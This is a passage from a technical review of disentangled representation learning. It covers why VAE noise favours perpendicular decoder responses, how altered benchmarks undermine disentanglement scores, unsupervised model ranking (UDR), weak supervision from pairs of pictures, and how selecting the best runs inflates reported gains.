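If the code is rotated by 45°, each new dimension mixes the two old ones and changes the picture by a distance of about 7.1, so the error becomes 50.5(σ_1² + σ_2²). The best choice for the same penalty is a variance of 0.01 in both dimensions, which gives an error of 1.01, five times as large as before. In the original code, the encoder could keep the noise low in the dimension with the large effect and let it grow in the other. Both dimensions of the rotated code have large effects, and the same penalty allows too little precision to keep the noise low enough in both.

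The two changes span a parallelogram, and rotating the code doesn't change its area. The smallest possible error depends on the product of the two side lengths, which for a fixed area is smallest when the sides are perpendicular. In an example by Rolínek and colleagues, a 45° rotation raises the error from 24.5 to 52.4 in their units. The sides are only nearly perpendicular in their starting decoder, and exactly perpendicular sides would give an error of 23.2.

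This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. An image decoder isn't linear, so the resemblance holds only for small changes around each code. Moving a heart to the right changes different pixels depending on where the heart is, but at each position the pixel changes caused by one code dimension can still be perpendicular to those caused by the others.

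Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear decoders. They assume that every active dimension has little noise, that the decoder ignores every passive one, and that the decoder is roughly linear over the range of the noise. They hold the reconstructions from the mean codes fixed and vary only the noise levels and the local rotations. Every arrangement that then minimises their measure of the error from noise makes the decoder's responses to different dimensions perpendicular at every data point. The proof doesn't cover the training of the network's weights, so it describes a pressure towards perpendicular responses but doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. The assumption about noise seems realistic, because on dSprites the simplified penalty that follows from it stayed within 3% of the real one for the last 98% of training with five code dimensions, and the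 last 91% with ten.

### When two factors have equal effects

Perpendicular directions are not always unique. If both dimensions in the example changed the picture by a distance of 10, the error would be 2 both before and after the rotation. Every rotation would give the same error, so the model would learn one of them by chance.

Rolínek and colleagues trained a linear β-VAE on points from a flat rectangle placed in three-dimensional space. The two factors were the positions along its sides. They scored the model with a variant of MIG that uses how well one latent dimension predicts a factor in place of mutual information. When the sides were equally long, different training runs learned different rotations of the factors, and the score averaged 0.51. The average rose to 0.76 when one side was 1.2 times as long as the other, and to 0.98 when it was 1.5 times as long.

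Little pressure is therefore enough to separate the factors in this simple setting. By the same calculation as before, a 45° rotation increases the error from noise by only 1.7% when the ratio is 1.2, and by 8.3% when it is 1.5. The two factors were independent and evenly spread in all three cases, so linear independent component analysis could have recovered them even from the equal-sided square, but the β-VAE needed their variances to differ.

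### What happens without independent noise

If independent noise causes the alignment, then an encoder that can produce correlated noise should lose it. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by letting the encoder output a full covariance matrix. Simon and colleagues went further. They kept the rest of their β-VAE the same but replaced the encoder's bell curve with a normalising flow, an invertible network that can turn simple noise into a complicated distribution.

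| Test | Data | Score | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues | Square, linear | Prediction gap | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| | Square, nonlinear | Prediction gap | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| | dSprites | Prediction gap | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Simon and colleagues | dSprites | MIG | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| | Shapes3D | MIG | 0.228 | 0.062 |

The score fell every time. On dSprites, the model with correlated noise did hardly better than an ordinary autoencoder with no noise, which scored 0.09 on the prediction gap. Runs varied a lot, however. On Shapes3D, the ordinary β-VAE had an average MIG of 0.228 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so some runs barely separated any factors.

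The result with the flow also counts against the idea that pushing the dimensions towards independence is enough to separate factors. If it were enough, a more flexible encoder should help, because it can match the target distribution more closely. Simon and colleagues add that normalising flows trained without a VAE also learn codes that are close to independent and normally distributed, but don't generally separate factors.

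Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, repeated the comparison on dSprites at several values of β, with ten code dimensions and five runs per setting. With independent noise, both MIG and a measure of how perpendicular the responses were broadly increased with β. With a full covariance matrix, neither showed a clear trend. Allen plots these results but doesn't list the scores. On photographs of celebrities, the model with independent noise had separate dimensions for background shade, face direction and lighting, while the full-covariance model mixed such features more. The full-covariance model reconstructed the images about as well, so the mixing wasn't due to a failure to learn. This comparison relies on judging traversals by eye.

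Allen also uses the mechanism to explain the effect of β. If the decoder assumes normally distributed errors in the pixels, raising β has the same effect as assuming larger errors. The encoder's noise then spreads over a wider region around each code, and the pressure towards perpendicular responses covers that region. This suggests starting with a high β and lowering it later. When Allen reduced β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites, the model kept its factors separate and produced sharp reconstructions, a combination neither fixed value achieved.

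### Altering the benchmarks

Perpendicular responses lead to the true factors only if those factors change the pictures in perpendicular directions and by unequal amounts. Wall colour and object colour in Shapes3D fit these conditions very well. They affect different pixels, so the changes they make are exactly perpendicular, and the wall usually covers more pixels than the object.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, asked what would happen to the scores if the pictures lacked this convenient structure. They altered dSprites and Shapes3D slightly, in these steps:

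1. Train β-VAEs from many random starts and keep the ones with the highest and lowest MIG.
2. Freeze their encoders, so that each picture keeps one disentangled code and one entangled code.
3. Train another network to add a faint pattern to each picture, based only on the picture's true factor values. The pattern should make the picture easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one.
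4. Apply the patterns to the whole data set and train new models on it.

The pattern changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. For comparison, the team added random noise of the same size to the original pictures. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

| Method | dSprites: original | altered | random noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
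| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The result is clear on Shapes3D, where the β-VAE's score fell from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder, while random noise did no harm. The evidence from dSprites is weaker. Random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score by more than half as much as the designed pattern did, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise obscures the factors with small effects, such as rotation, because dSprites pictures vary so little. The result also depends on the choice of score. The β-VAE's DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D fell from 0.73 to 0.43, but random noise alone lowered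 it to 0.56.

The last two methods in the table learn from sequences of frames rather than separate pictures. SlowVAE is a VAE trained on successive frames, on the assumption that few factors change much from one frame to the next. Earlier work had proved that this assumption makes the factors identifiable, yet SlowVAE lost three quarters of its MIG on Shapes3D when the data was altered. It seems to have relied more on the structure of the pictures than on how they changed over time. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which also uses the order of the frames but has no noisy encoder, was unaffected, so the factors were still recoverable from the altered data.

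Retuning the VAEs didn't solve the problem. A much stronger penalty recovered some of the lost MIG, but only once the models used fewer dimensions than there were factors. The team discarded those runs because such models can't represent every factor.

The entangled models mixed the factors systematically. In the four examples that Zietlow and colleagues show, two code dimensions form a plane where the angle gives the wall colour and the distance from the centre gives the orientation. This is an alternative way to organise the same pictures, and a faint pattern was enough to make it the better choice for training.

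The pattern arguably introduces a new property, because the network that draws it first compresses the factor values into a single number, which then has a visible effect of its own. A model that encodes this number isn't plainly wrong, so the benchmark scores depend on details that nobody would describe as factors. A high MIG on Shapes3D shows that a method's biases match the way those pictures vary, but not that the method would find the factors in pictures that vary differently. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure.

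### When perpendicular responses identify the factors

The impossibility theorem places no restriction on the decoder, so adding one can rule out the rival factors. In the portrait example, suppose hair length and hair darkness change the picture in perpendicular directions, by distances of 10 and 1. The changes produced by the rival factors w_1 and w_2 then have a dot product of (100 − 1)/2 = 49.5, so they are not perpendicular, and a method that accepted only perpendicular changes would reject these rivals. If both distances were 10, the dot product would be zero and the method would accept them, as in the experiment with the equal-sided square.

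Allen calls a generator disentangled if the probability density of its pictures splits into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by one code dimension. For independent code dimensions and a decoder that is continuous, one-to-one and differentiable almost everywhere, Allen proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold at almost every code:

- The responses to different code dimensions are perpendicular.
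- The size of the response to one dimension doesn't depend on the values of the others.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the trained decoder recovers the true factors, apart from their order and sign. The true process and the decoder must each meet both conditions, and they must generate the same distribution of pictures from normally distributed codes. The logarithm of the density must also curve by a different amount along each factor. In the linear case, this again means that the factors must cause unequal variance.

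Together, the two conditions are very restrictive. They imply that rescaling each factor separately could produce a decoder that preserves small distances, as rolling up a sheet of paper preserves distances on the sheet. Even dSprites doesn't satisfy this. Moving a large heart one step to the right changes more pixels than moving a small one, so how much the image changes with position depends on the shape's size. Photographs have the same problem, since turning a nearby face changes more of the picture than turning a distant one.

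The link to VAEs is also looser than the theorems themselves. For a given decoder and picture x, Allen starts from an exact formula for the covariance Σ of the best normally distributed noise:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βτ²)) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

Here d(z) is the decoder's output, τ² is the variance the decoder assumes for pixel errors, J contains the responses to small changes in each code dimension, and H contains the second derivatives. JᵀJ is diagonal exactly when the responses are perpendicular. Independent noise makes Σ diagonal, so training favours decoders for which the average on the right is diagonal too. But the off-diagonal entries can average to zero because positive and negative values cancel, or because the two terms cancel each other. Allen has to assume that this doesn't happen, and even then the condition on the size of the responses follows only approximately. These gaps may help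 explain why disentanglement in VAEs is so unreliable.

An earlier proof by Reizinger and colleagues (2022) seemed to establish the link between VAEs and perpendicular responses. Simon and colleagues cite it together with Allen's work, but Allen argues that the proof is invalid, partly because it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances. The inequality can fail when distances are squared. For example, the squares of 3 and 2 differ by 5, but the square of their difference is 1.

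### Identifying factors that depend on each other

Simon and colleagues drop Allen's condition on the size of the responses and allow the factors to depend on each other. Instead of independence, they require that each factor be bounded and that every combination of factor values be possible, even if some are rare.

A picture of a single white bar with slightly blurred ends shows why the range matters. One can describe the bar by its centre and half its width, or by the positions of its left and right ends. Moving the centre to the right darkens the left end and brightens the right end, whereas widening the bar brightens both, so the pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes cancel when summed, and the changes are perpendicular. Moving only the left end and moving only the right end affect different pixels, so those changes are perpendicular too. The sizes of all four changes are also suitable,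 so neither description is better than the other.

Suppose the centre can lie anywhere from 20 to 40 and the half-width can be anywhere from 2 to 8, in every combination. The left end can be as far right as 38, and the right end as far left as 22, but not in the same picture. Only the centre and half-width can take all combinations of their values, so the condition on the range selects them. The same reasoning favours horizontal and vertical position over position along two diagonals in dSprites. There, moving right and moving up have similar effects on average, and the local argument does not consistently favour either pair.

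Simon and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered, apart from their order and scale, if they are independent and at most one is normally distributed, or if they depend on each other and meet the condition on the range. In both cases the decoder must be one-to-one, have perpendicular responses everywhere, and be so smooth that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. For independent factors with an unlimited range, it must also behave regularly as a factor approaches its extremes.

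Buchholz and colleagues had already proved that perpendicular responses alone are not enough, so Simon and colleagues add a condition on how the response directions of any two permitted decoders relate to each other. If this relation changes when several code dimensions vary together, some change must also appear when they vary one at a time. Simon and colleagues argue that a change that appeared only when dimensions varied together would belong to no single factor. Because the condition concerns pairs of decoders, it is hard to check for a particular set of pictures.

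An experiment tested the theory on simulated data with three, six or nine factors, using 720 trained normalising flows in total. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Flows with a penalty on overlapping responses often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The simulated data met the main assumptions by design, so the experiment supports the theorem but does not show that it applies to photographs.

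Real images, and even the standard test images, often violate these assumptions. In dSprites, shape can't change by a small amount, so it has no response direction. Rotation returns to its starting point after a full turn, and a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the picture doesn't determine the angle. The fruit collection contains no red bananas, which breaks the condition on combinations. In a photograph of a face, lighting and head direction both change the shading of the same cheek, and the products need not add up to zero.

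Simon and colleagues answer that perpendicular influence is part of what they mean by a factor, not a property to verify in each data set. The theorem therefore states which properties can be recovered, if they exist. Whether the properties that people name, such as age or expression, have perpendicular influence remains an empirical question.

### Building in the preference directly

A VAE tends towards perpendicular responses only as a side effect of its noise, but other models can be trained with an objective that encourages them directly. Wei and colleagues (2021), whose work Allen cites in support, improved disentanglement in an image generator without encoder noise by penalising overlapping responses.

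Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, did the same for normalising flows trained on photographs. Their entropy-ordered flows subtract the following penalty, with an adjustable weight, from the usual measure of fit:

Σ_j ln ‖J_j‖ − ln |J|

‖J_j‖ is the length of the response to code dimension z_j, and |J| is the volume that all the responses span. The penalty is zero only when the responses are perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, the original code has a penalty of ln(10 × 1) − ln 10 = 0, and rotating it by 45° raises the penalty to ln 50.5 − ln 10 = 1.62. For a linear decoder, Galperin and Köthe prove that the best solution is exactly PCA.

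A flow's code has as many dimensions as the picture has numbers, which is 12,288 for the largest pictures used. After training, the method sorts the dimensions by how much the picture varies along each one, and a user can keep as many as needed, whereas a VAE user has to choose the size of the code before training. The extra penalty makes training take about 2.5 times as much computation as for an ordinary flow.

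When Galperin and Köthe retrained the flow on photographs of celebrities with a different seed, up to 150 features recurred. Tuned versions of the β-VAE had at most 16 recurring features, and ordinary flows had none. Some features were very specific, such as the direction of the eyes, and the most localised one affected only 3% of the pixels.

These counts measure agreement between runs, not whether the runs find the true factors, which are unknown for such photographs. Some of the recurring features are wave-like patterns that describe backgrounds and have no obvious meaning. Galperin and Köthe suspect, without proving it, that perpendicular decoders with independent codes can't represent every distribution of pictures. They therefore penalise overlap instead of forbidding it, and accept some loss of fit in exchange for more stable features.

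Quantised codes rely on a different assumption. The method in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, which beat β-TCVAE on modularity, limits the values each code dimension can take, which makes many mixtures of factors impossible. For example, if two factors each take the values −1, 0 and 1, their sum takes five values, from −2 to 2, and a dimension limited to three values can't store it.

Limiting the number of values doesn't rule out every code that mixes the factors. A sum that wraps around, like the one used earlier for positions in dSprites, needs only three values. Two such sums can store both factors without losing information, even though each dimension mixes them. If training avoids such codes, it is probably because wrapped sums are harder for the networks to learn, since a small change in a factor can make the code jump from one end of its range to the other. The limit would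 then separate the factors only when combined with a preference for simple relationships between codes and pictures.

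## Choosing and comparing trained models

A user who tries six penalty strengths with ten seeds each has to choose among 60 models that encode the same pictures differently. The user can't compare them by MIG or modularity score, because both require factor labels that the user doesn't have. A researcher working on a benchmark can compute these scores, but choosing a model by them uses labels even if training didn't. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, argue that picking a run by looking at its traversals is also supervision, and that researchers should make it explicit.

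### Carrying settings over from labelled data

A user without labels could tune a method on a labelled data set and reuse the settings elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues tested this idea on the models from their large study. They drew a data set, a score and a seed at random and picked the combination of method and strength with the highest score. They then used another seed and counted how often that combination did at least as well as a randomly chosen one.

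| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Random choice would succeed slightly more than half the time, since ties count as successes. Even with the same data and the same score, the chosen settings lost in 18% of trials, partly because the best combination can change with the random seed. The right-hand column applies to a user with unlabelled pictures, for whom tuning helps little. Changing the score lowered the success rate almost as much as changing the data set, so tuning on MIG is a poor way to find a model that does well on another score.

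### Ranking runs by their agreement

Duan and colleagues do without labels by comparing runs with each other. Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled codes resemble one another, whereas entangled codes each mix the factors differently. It has five steps:

1. Train several models at every setting, changing only the seed.
2. Pair each model with others trained at the same setting.
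3. Encode the same pictures with both models in a pair, and measure how closely each code dimension of one follows each dimension of the other.
4. Score the pair by how nearly each dimension has a single counterpart in the other model.
5. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

For models i and j, the score in step 4 is:

UDR_ij = [Σ_b max_a R(a, b)² / Σ_a R(a, b) + Σ_a max_b R(a, b)² / Σ_b R(a, b)] / (d_i + d_j)

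R(a, b) is the absolute strength of the relationship between dimension a of one model and dimension b of the other. It can be a rank correlation or a lasso regression weight, which worked slightly better. The two outer sums cover only informative dimensions, those with a Kullback–Leibler penalty above 0.01, and d_i and d_j are the numbers of such dimensions. Reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs doesn't change the result, because the formula uses the best match anywhere in the other code and R ignores sign.

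Suppose each model has two informative dimensions. If the second model has learned the same code as the first but in reverse order, R contains two ones and two zeros, and the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. If the second model's code is instead the first model's code rotated by 45°, all four correlations are about 0.71. Each of the four terms is then 0.5/1.41 = 0.35, so their average, the score, is also 0.35.

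Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models from six methods on dSprites, Shapes3D and Cars3D, judging the Cars3D results by eye. UDR's rank correlation with the label-based scores averaged 0.54. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this means that UDR and a label-based score put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 69% of the time. Two label-based scores, whose correlation averaged 0.67, do so about 74% of the time. For MIG alone, the correlation with UDR ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the method, the data set and the version of UDR.

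The number of comparisons matters less. For β-VAEs on dSprites, the correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45. A few seeds per setting could therefore be enough, although that still means training several times as many models as using one seed.

A good run can only get a high UDR score if other runs match it, so one success among 49 failures would go unnoticed. Comparing each model with runs at all hyperparameter settings, instead of only its own, reduces this problem. It also raised the average correlation with the label-based scores to 0.60. Duan and colleagues recommend comparing across all settings when choosing a single model, and within each setting when choosing a setting.

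UDR also doesn't penalize missing factors. Two models that encode horizontal and vertical position in dSprites, but not shape, size or rotation, can match each other perfectly. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that such models often score higher than models that encode every factor. They suggest comparing models that have the same number of informative dimensions.

### Do good codes resemble each other?

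UDR's premise relies on the preference for certain directions that Rolínek and colleagues traced to independent noise. Their experiment with rectangles fits this premise well, since runs disagreed only when the sides were equal or nearly equal.

But runs can also agree on the wrong directions. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.8 and change the picture by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. A linear VAE learns the principal components, which here are the directions of the factors' sum and difference, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Because these variances are so unequal, every run should find the same two directions under a mild penalty, and UDR should be close to 1. Yet each dimension is related equally strongly to both factors, so the modularity score is zero. Träuble and colleagues found this kind of mixing in real models when they made size and viewing angle dependent.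 Duan and colleagues compared UDR with label-based scores only on data sets with independent factors, so their results don't test this case.

Good codes can also differ between runs. A β-VAE may store rotation as a sine and a cosine, but nothing determines which angle counts as zero. If two runs choose zero points 45° apart, each dimension of one correlates at about 0.71 with both dimensions of the other. UDR then gives these dimensions the same low score as a rotated code, although both runs describe the angle equally well. Duan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because UDR assumes that each factor is a single continuous number and that the code only rises or only falls as the factor increases.

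UDR therefore measures how reproducible a code is. Reproducibility is a useful guide to disentanglement when the factors are independent and have unequal effects on the image, but a user without labels can't easily check either condition.

### What a few labels add

A few labels can replace these assumptions with direct evidence. In their few-label study, Locatello and colleagues assumed that a user could label 100 or 1,000 pictures from dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB or Shapes3D. A hundred pictures are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

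They first used the labels only to choose models. They trained 23,040 models without labels, in groups of 36 that shared a method but varied in regularization strength and random seed. They then computed MIG, DCI disentanglement or SAP on the labelled pictures and used the score to select the best model in each group. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were unsuitable because they require control over the factors.

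On dSprites, MIG and DCI disentanglement computed from 100 pictures ranked the models much as most scores, except modularity, did when computed from 10,000 test pictures. SAP was less reliable with 100 labels because it has to train a classifier for every factor, and the car type in Cars3D alone has 183 values. The 2020 study of unsupervised methods found that rankings from 100 examples were much less stable than rankings from 10,000. Both findings can be true, since a noisy ranking may still separate good models from poor ones even if it misorders models of similar quality.

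They then used the labels in training as well, for another 28,800 models. They scaled each factor v_k to run from 0 to 1 and added this penalty on the labelled pictures:

−Σ_k [v_k ln s(μ_k) + (1 − v_k) ln(1 − s(μ_k))]

Here μ_k is the mean of code dimension z_k, and the logistic function s converts μ_k to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty ties each factor to one dimension, so a rotated code fits the labels worse, even though it would fit unlabelled pictures equally well. Training used nine tenths of the labelled pictures, and model selection used the rest.

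Locatello and colleagues compared the two approaches by repeatedly picking a data set and a disentanglement score at random and checking which approach had produced the better model. If the approaches were equally good, each would produce the better model half the time.

| Labels | How often training on them won |
|---|---|
| 100, exact | 70.5% |
| 100, with at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
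| 100, each value with a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| 100, for only two of the factors | 50.0% |
| 1,000, for only two of the factors | 62.6% |

Training on the labels usually worked better than using them only to choose among trained models, even when the labels were coarse or partly wrong. With 100 labelled pictures, this advantage disappeared if only two factors were labelled. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more factors roughly rather than fewer factors precisely. On SmallNORB, an encoder trained only on the labelled pictures did worse than models that also used the unlabelled ones.

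### How pairs of pictures escape the theorem

Labeling requires someone to name the factors and read off their values. It can be easier to collect pictures that have something in common. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) gives the example of photographs of different people wearing the same glasses, which are easier to gather than labels for styles of glasses.

Such pairs contain information that single pictures lack. In the portrait example from the proof, a face with a hair length of 1 and a hair darkness of 0.5 could equally have come from the rival factors w_1 = 1.06 and w_2 = 0.35. Suppose a second portrait, taken after a haircut, has a length of 0 and the same darkness. Only one true factor has changed, but both rival factors have changed, w_1 to 0.35 and w_2 to −0.35. A model that has to represent the difference within each pair as a change in one factor therefore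 can't use the rival factors, even though they give single portraits the same distribution as the true factors do.

In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that pairs of pictures can be enough to recover the true factors, however many there are. The two pictures in a pair share a random subset of the factors and differ in the other k. The model is given k but not which factors changed. The factors must be continuous, independent and identically distributed, and the decoder must be smooth and invertible. Any model that reproduces the distribution of the pairs and has the same sharing structure must then recover the true factors, apart from their order and scale.

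The proof starts with pairs that all share the same subset of factors. To explain these pairs, the model must keep the shared and changed factors in separate groups of dimensions, though it may still mix factors within a group. Other pairs share other subsets, and the overlaps split the groups further. If some pairs of portraits share hair length and darkness while others share hair length and head direction, only hair length is in both subsets, so it must have its own dimension. The theorem therefore requires that each factor is sometimes the only one two shared subsets have in common. If length and darkness always changed together, the pairs would not be enough to separate them.

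The training method based on this idea, Ada-GVAE, doesn't require k as an input. It encodes both pictures and computes, for each dimension, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two encoder distributions. It treats a dimension as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences, and replaces that dimension's two distributions with their average. The decoder then rebuilds both pictures from codes that differ only in the remaining dimensions. The rest of the objective is the same as the β-VAE's.

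The midpoint rule can find the wrong k even when the encoder is disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues say it always finds the right one. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared difference between the means divided by 2σ². Suppose σ is 0.1 and two factors have changed, one shifting the mean of its dimension by 1 and the other by 0.1. The divergences are 50 and 0.5, so the threshold is about 25, and the method wrongly treats the second factor as unchanged.

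The method worked well despite this. Locatello and colleagues constructed pairs from dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D by redrawing anywhere from one factor to all but one. They trained 6,000 models on the pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. Ada-GVAE clearly outperformed the unsupervised methods on DCI disentanglement, and remained competitive even with the best unsupervised models chosen using labels. It did better when fewer factors changed. The paper presents these results mostly as plots, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A β of 1 usually worked best, which suggests that the pairs produced the disentanglement that other methods need a heavy penalty to achieve.

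Locatello and colleagues used reconstruction error, which requires no labels, to choose among the models trained on pairs. Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing an ordinary VAE. It is more useful with pairs because a rotated code spreads a single change over several dimensions, and the reconstruction gets worse if the method averages any of them. The error therefore depends on how the code arranges the factors.

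Knowing which factor changed can improve the results further, but only if that knowledge is complete. GVAE, an older method that relies on this knowledge, did worse when it was given the name of only one of the factors that had changed. Natural pairs, such as successive video frames, may also violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem concerns what information the data contain and doesn't guarantee that training will use that information, as SlowVAE's poor results on the altered version of Shapes3D showed.

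### How selection creates false gains

Choosing the best run is reasonable for someone who wants one good model, but it distorts comparisons between methods. Suppose two methods are identical, and the MIG of each run is normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected best score depends on the number of runs:

| Runs | Expected best MIG |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
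| 5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.52 |
| 300 | 0.59 |

If a team trains its own method 50 times and an equally good baseline five times, then reports the best run of each, its method will appear better by about 0.11 on average. Comparing its best run with the baseline's average raises the false gain to 0.22. The last row corresponds to a search over six strengths with 50 seeds each, assuming strength makes no difference.

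Giving both methods the same number of runs removes this advantage, but comparing the best runs still favours unreliable methods. If one method's standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.10, its best of 50 runs would average 0.64. Its typical run would be no better, so a user who can't identify the best run would gain nothing from the higher maximum.

Comparing averages is fairer but takes more runs than many papers use. With ten runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.045, so chance alone often produces gaps of up to 0.09. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 63 runs per method.

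Choosing the score after seeing the results has a similar effect. If six scores were independent, a given one of two identical methods would come out ahead on at least one score 98% of the time. Real scores are correlated, which lowers this figure, but they disagree enough that the choice of score can still determine which method looks better.

### Reporting in recent papers

*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, from July 2026, adds a term to the VAE objective that encourages each code dimension to have high entropy. It trained ten seeds and reports one for each family of models. On that seed, the new term raised the β-VAE's FactorVAE score from 0.847 to 0.891 but lowered its BetaVAE score from 0.508 to 0.486. For the ordinary VAE, both scores fell. The abstract gives the FactorVAE gain for the β-VAE but not the declines, which the body of the paper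 discusses. The body also states that the results are not evidence about expected performance or statistical significance, and that a third kind of score is needed to resolve the disagreement between the FactorVAE and BetaVAE scores.

The abstract also reports a gain of 9–14% on a correlation-based score that the paper introduces. For each factor, this score adds the two largest correlations with the code dimensions. A perfect code with one dimension per factor gets 1 + 0 = 1 for each factor. A code whose two dimensions are the sum and difference of two independent factors with equal variance gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 for each. Because this mixed code scores higher than the perfect one, a gain on this score is not evidence of better separation.

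*GDLAM*, from September 2026, divides its latent code for robot movements into four groups and compares it with five earlier models. It reports a modularity of 0.86, a MIG of 0.68 and a DCI of 0.88, while the best earlier model has 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60. The table doesn't show how much the scores vary between seeds. The paper calls these scores "label-free" because training used no factor labels, but computing the scores requires the robot's recorded actions.

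The modularity comparison is also uneven. GDLAM pools the information within each of its four groups before applying the formula, but treats each earlier model's whole code as a single group. A perfect code with seven dimensions, each sharing one bit with a different one of the seven factors, would then score 0, because the single group shares the same amount of information with every factor. Splitting the same code as evenly as possible into four groups would raise the score to 0.875, even though three of the groups would each hold two factors. The gap between 0.86 and 0.58 could therefore come partly from how the paper groups the dimensions.

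GDLAM also tests its components by removing them one at a time. According to the main text, removing the term that separates static appearance from motion lowers DCI from 0.88 to 0.64, one of the largest drops. An appendix gives 0.83 for what appears to be the same test and calls the effect the smallest of the four. The appendix figures are averages over four seeds with no spread reported, so a reader can't tell whether chance explains the difference.

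The 2025 paper on modular compositional bias, discussed earlier, is an example of better reporting. It gave averages over ten seeds with their spread, so readers could distinguish its large advantage on MPI3D from differences that chance could explain.

### What a credible comparison reports

A comparison should give every method the same number of runs, including those used for tuning, and state that number. It should show the scores of all runs at the chosen setting, or at least their average and spread. Those runs should use new seeds, since scores from the seeds used to choose the setting will tend to be too high. The best run can also be shown, labelled as such.

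The rule for selecting a model matters as much as the number of runs. If the rule uses labels, the paper should say how many and include a baseline trained on the same labels. If it uses unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), the paper should report the number of informative dimensions, so that readers can tell whether the selected model merely encodes fewer factors. For models trained on pairs, the paper should describe how the pairs were produced and how many factors typically changed within a pair.

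Researchers should choose the scores before seeing the results and specify the details that can affect the scores: mean or sampled codes, the number and type of bins, the treatment of empty dimensions and any grouping of dimensions. A paper that makes a general claim about disentanglement should report a measure of explicitness alongside MIG and modularity. Publishing the factor-code matrix for a typical run, with results for each factor, lets readers check for differences that don't show in the averages. Good settings rarely carry over from one data set to another, so a claim that one method is generally better also needs results from several data sets, with the tuning procedure fixed in advance for all.

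## Whether higher scores bring practical benefits

A higher score is only worth having if it brings some benefit. Researchers need to test both whether separating the factors helps with later tasks and whether MIG, the modularity score or another metric can predict which models will help. One could be true without the other, because a separated code might help even if no score reliably measured its separation, and a score might track success for a reason unrelated to separation.

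### Learning from fewer examples

Locatello and colleagues used the models from their large study to test whether classifiers need fewer labels when trained on disentangled representations. They trained logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees to predict every factor from the mean codes, using 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labelled examples. To measure how efficiently a code supports learning, they divided the average accuracy with 100 examples by the average accuracy with 10,000.

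Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a higher ratio. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where boosted trees learned more efficiently from models with a higher MIG or DCI disentanglement. Cars3D showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Trees may benefit more than logistic regression because each split tests a single code dimension. If a factor is the sum of two dimensions, a tree needs many splits to approximate it, whereas logistic regression already computes weighted sums.

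The ratio is an imperfect measure of usefulness. A code that gives only 30% accuracy with both 100 and 10,000 examples gets a perfect ratio of 1. Some AnnealedVAE models on the *Scream* pictures had high ratios for this reason. A more useful code can also have a lower ratio. A code that gives 50% accuracy with 100 examples and 60% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.83, while one that gives 65% and 95% has a ratio of only 0.68, even though it is more accurate with either number of examples.

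The results for plain accuracy were more favourable. Every score except modularity correlated with accuracy on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but the correlation was weak or absent on other data sets, such as Cars3D. Accuracy also depends on how much information the code contains. Noise lowers both MIG and accuracy, even when every factor keeps its own dimension, so the two can rise together even if the factors are no better separated. The modularity score doesn't account for the amount of information, which may be why it didn't correlate with accuracy.

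Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better models might give a different result. Predicting one factor at a time from the code is also a simple task, and they expected larger benefits in tasks that depend on how the code arranges information.

### Visual reasoning

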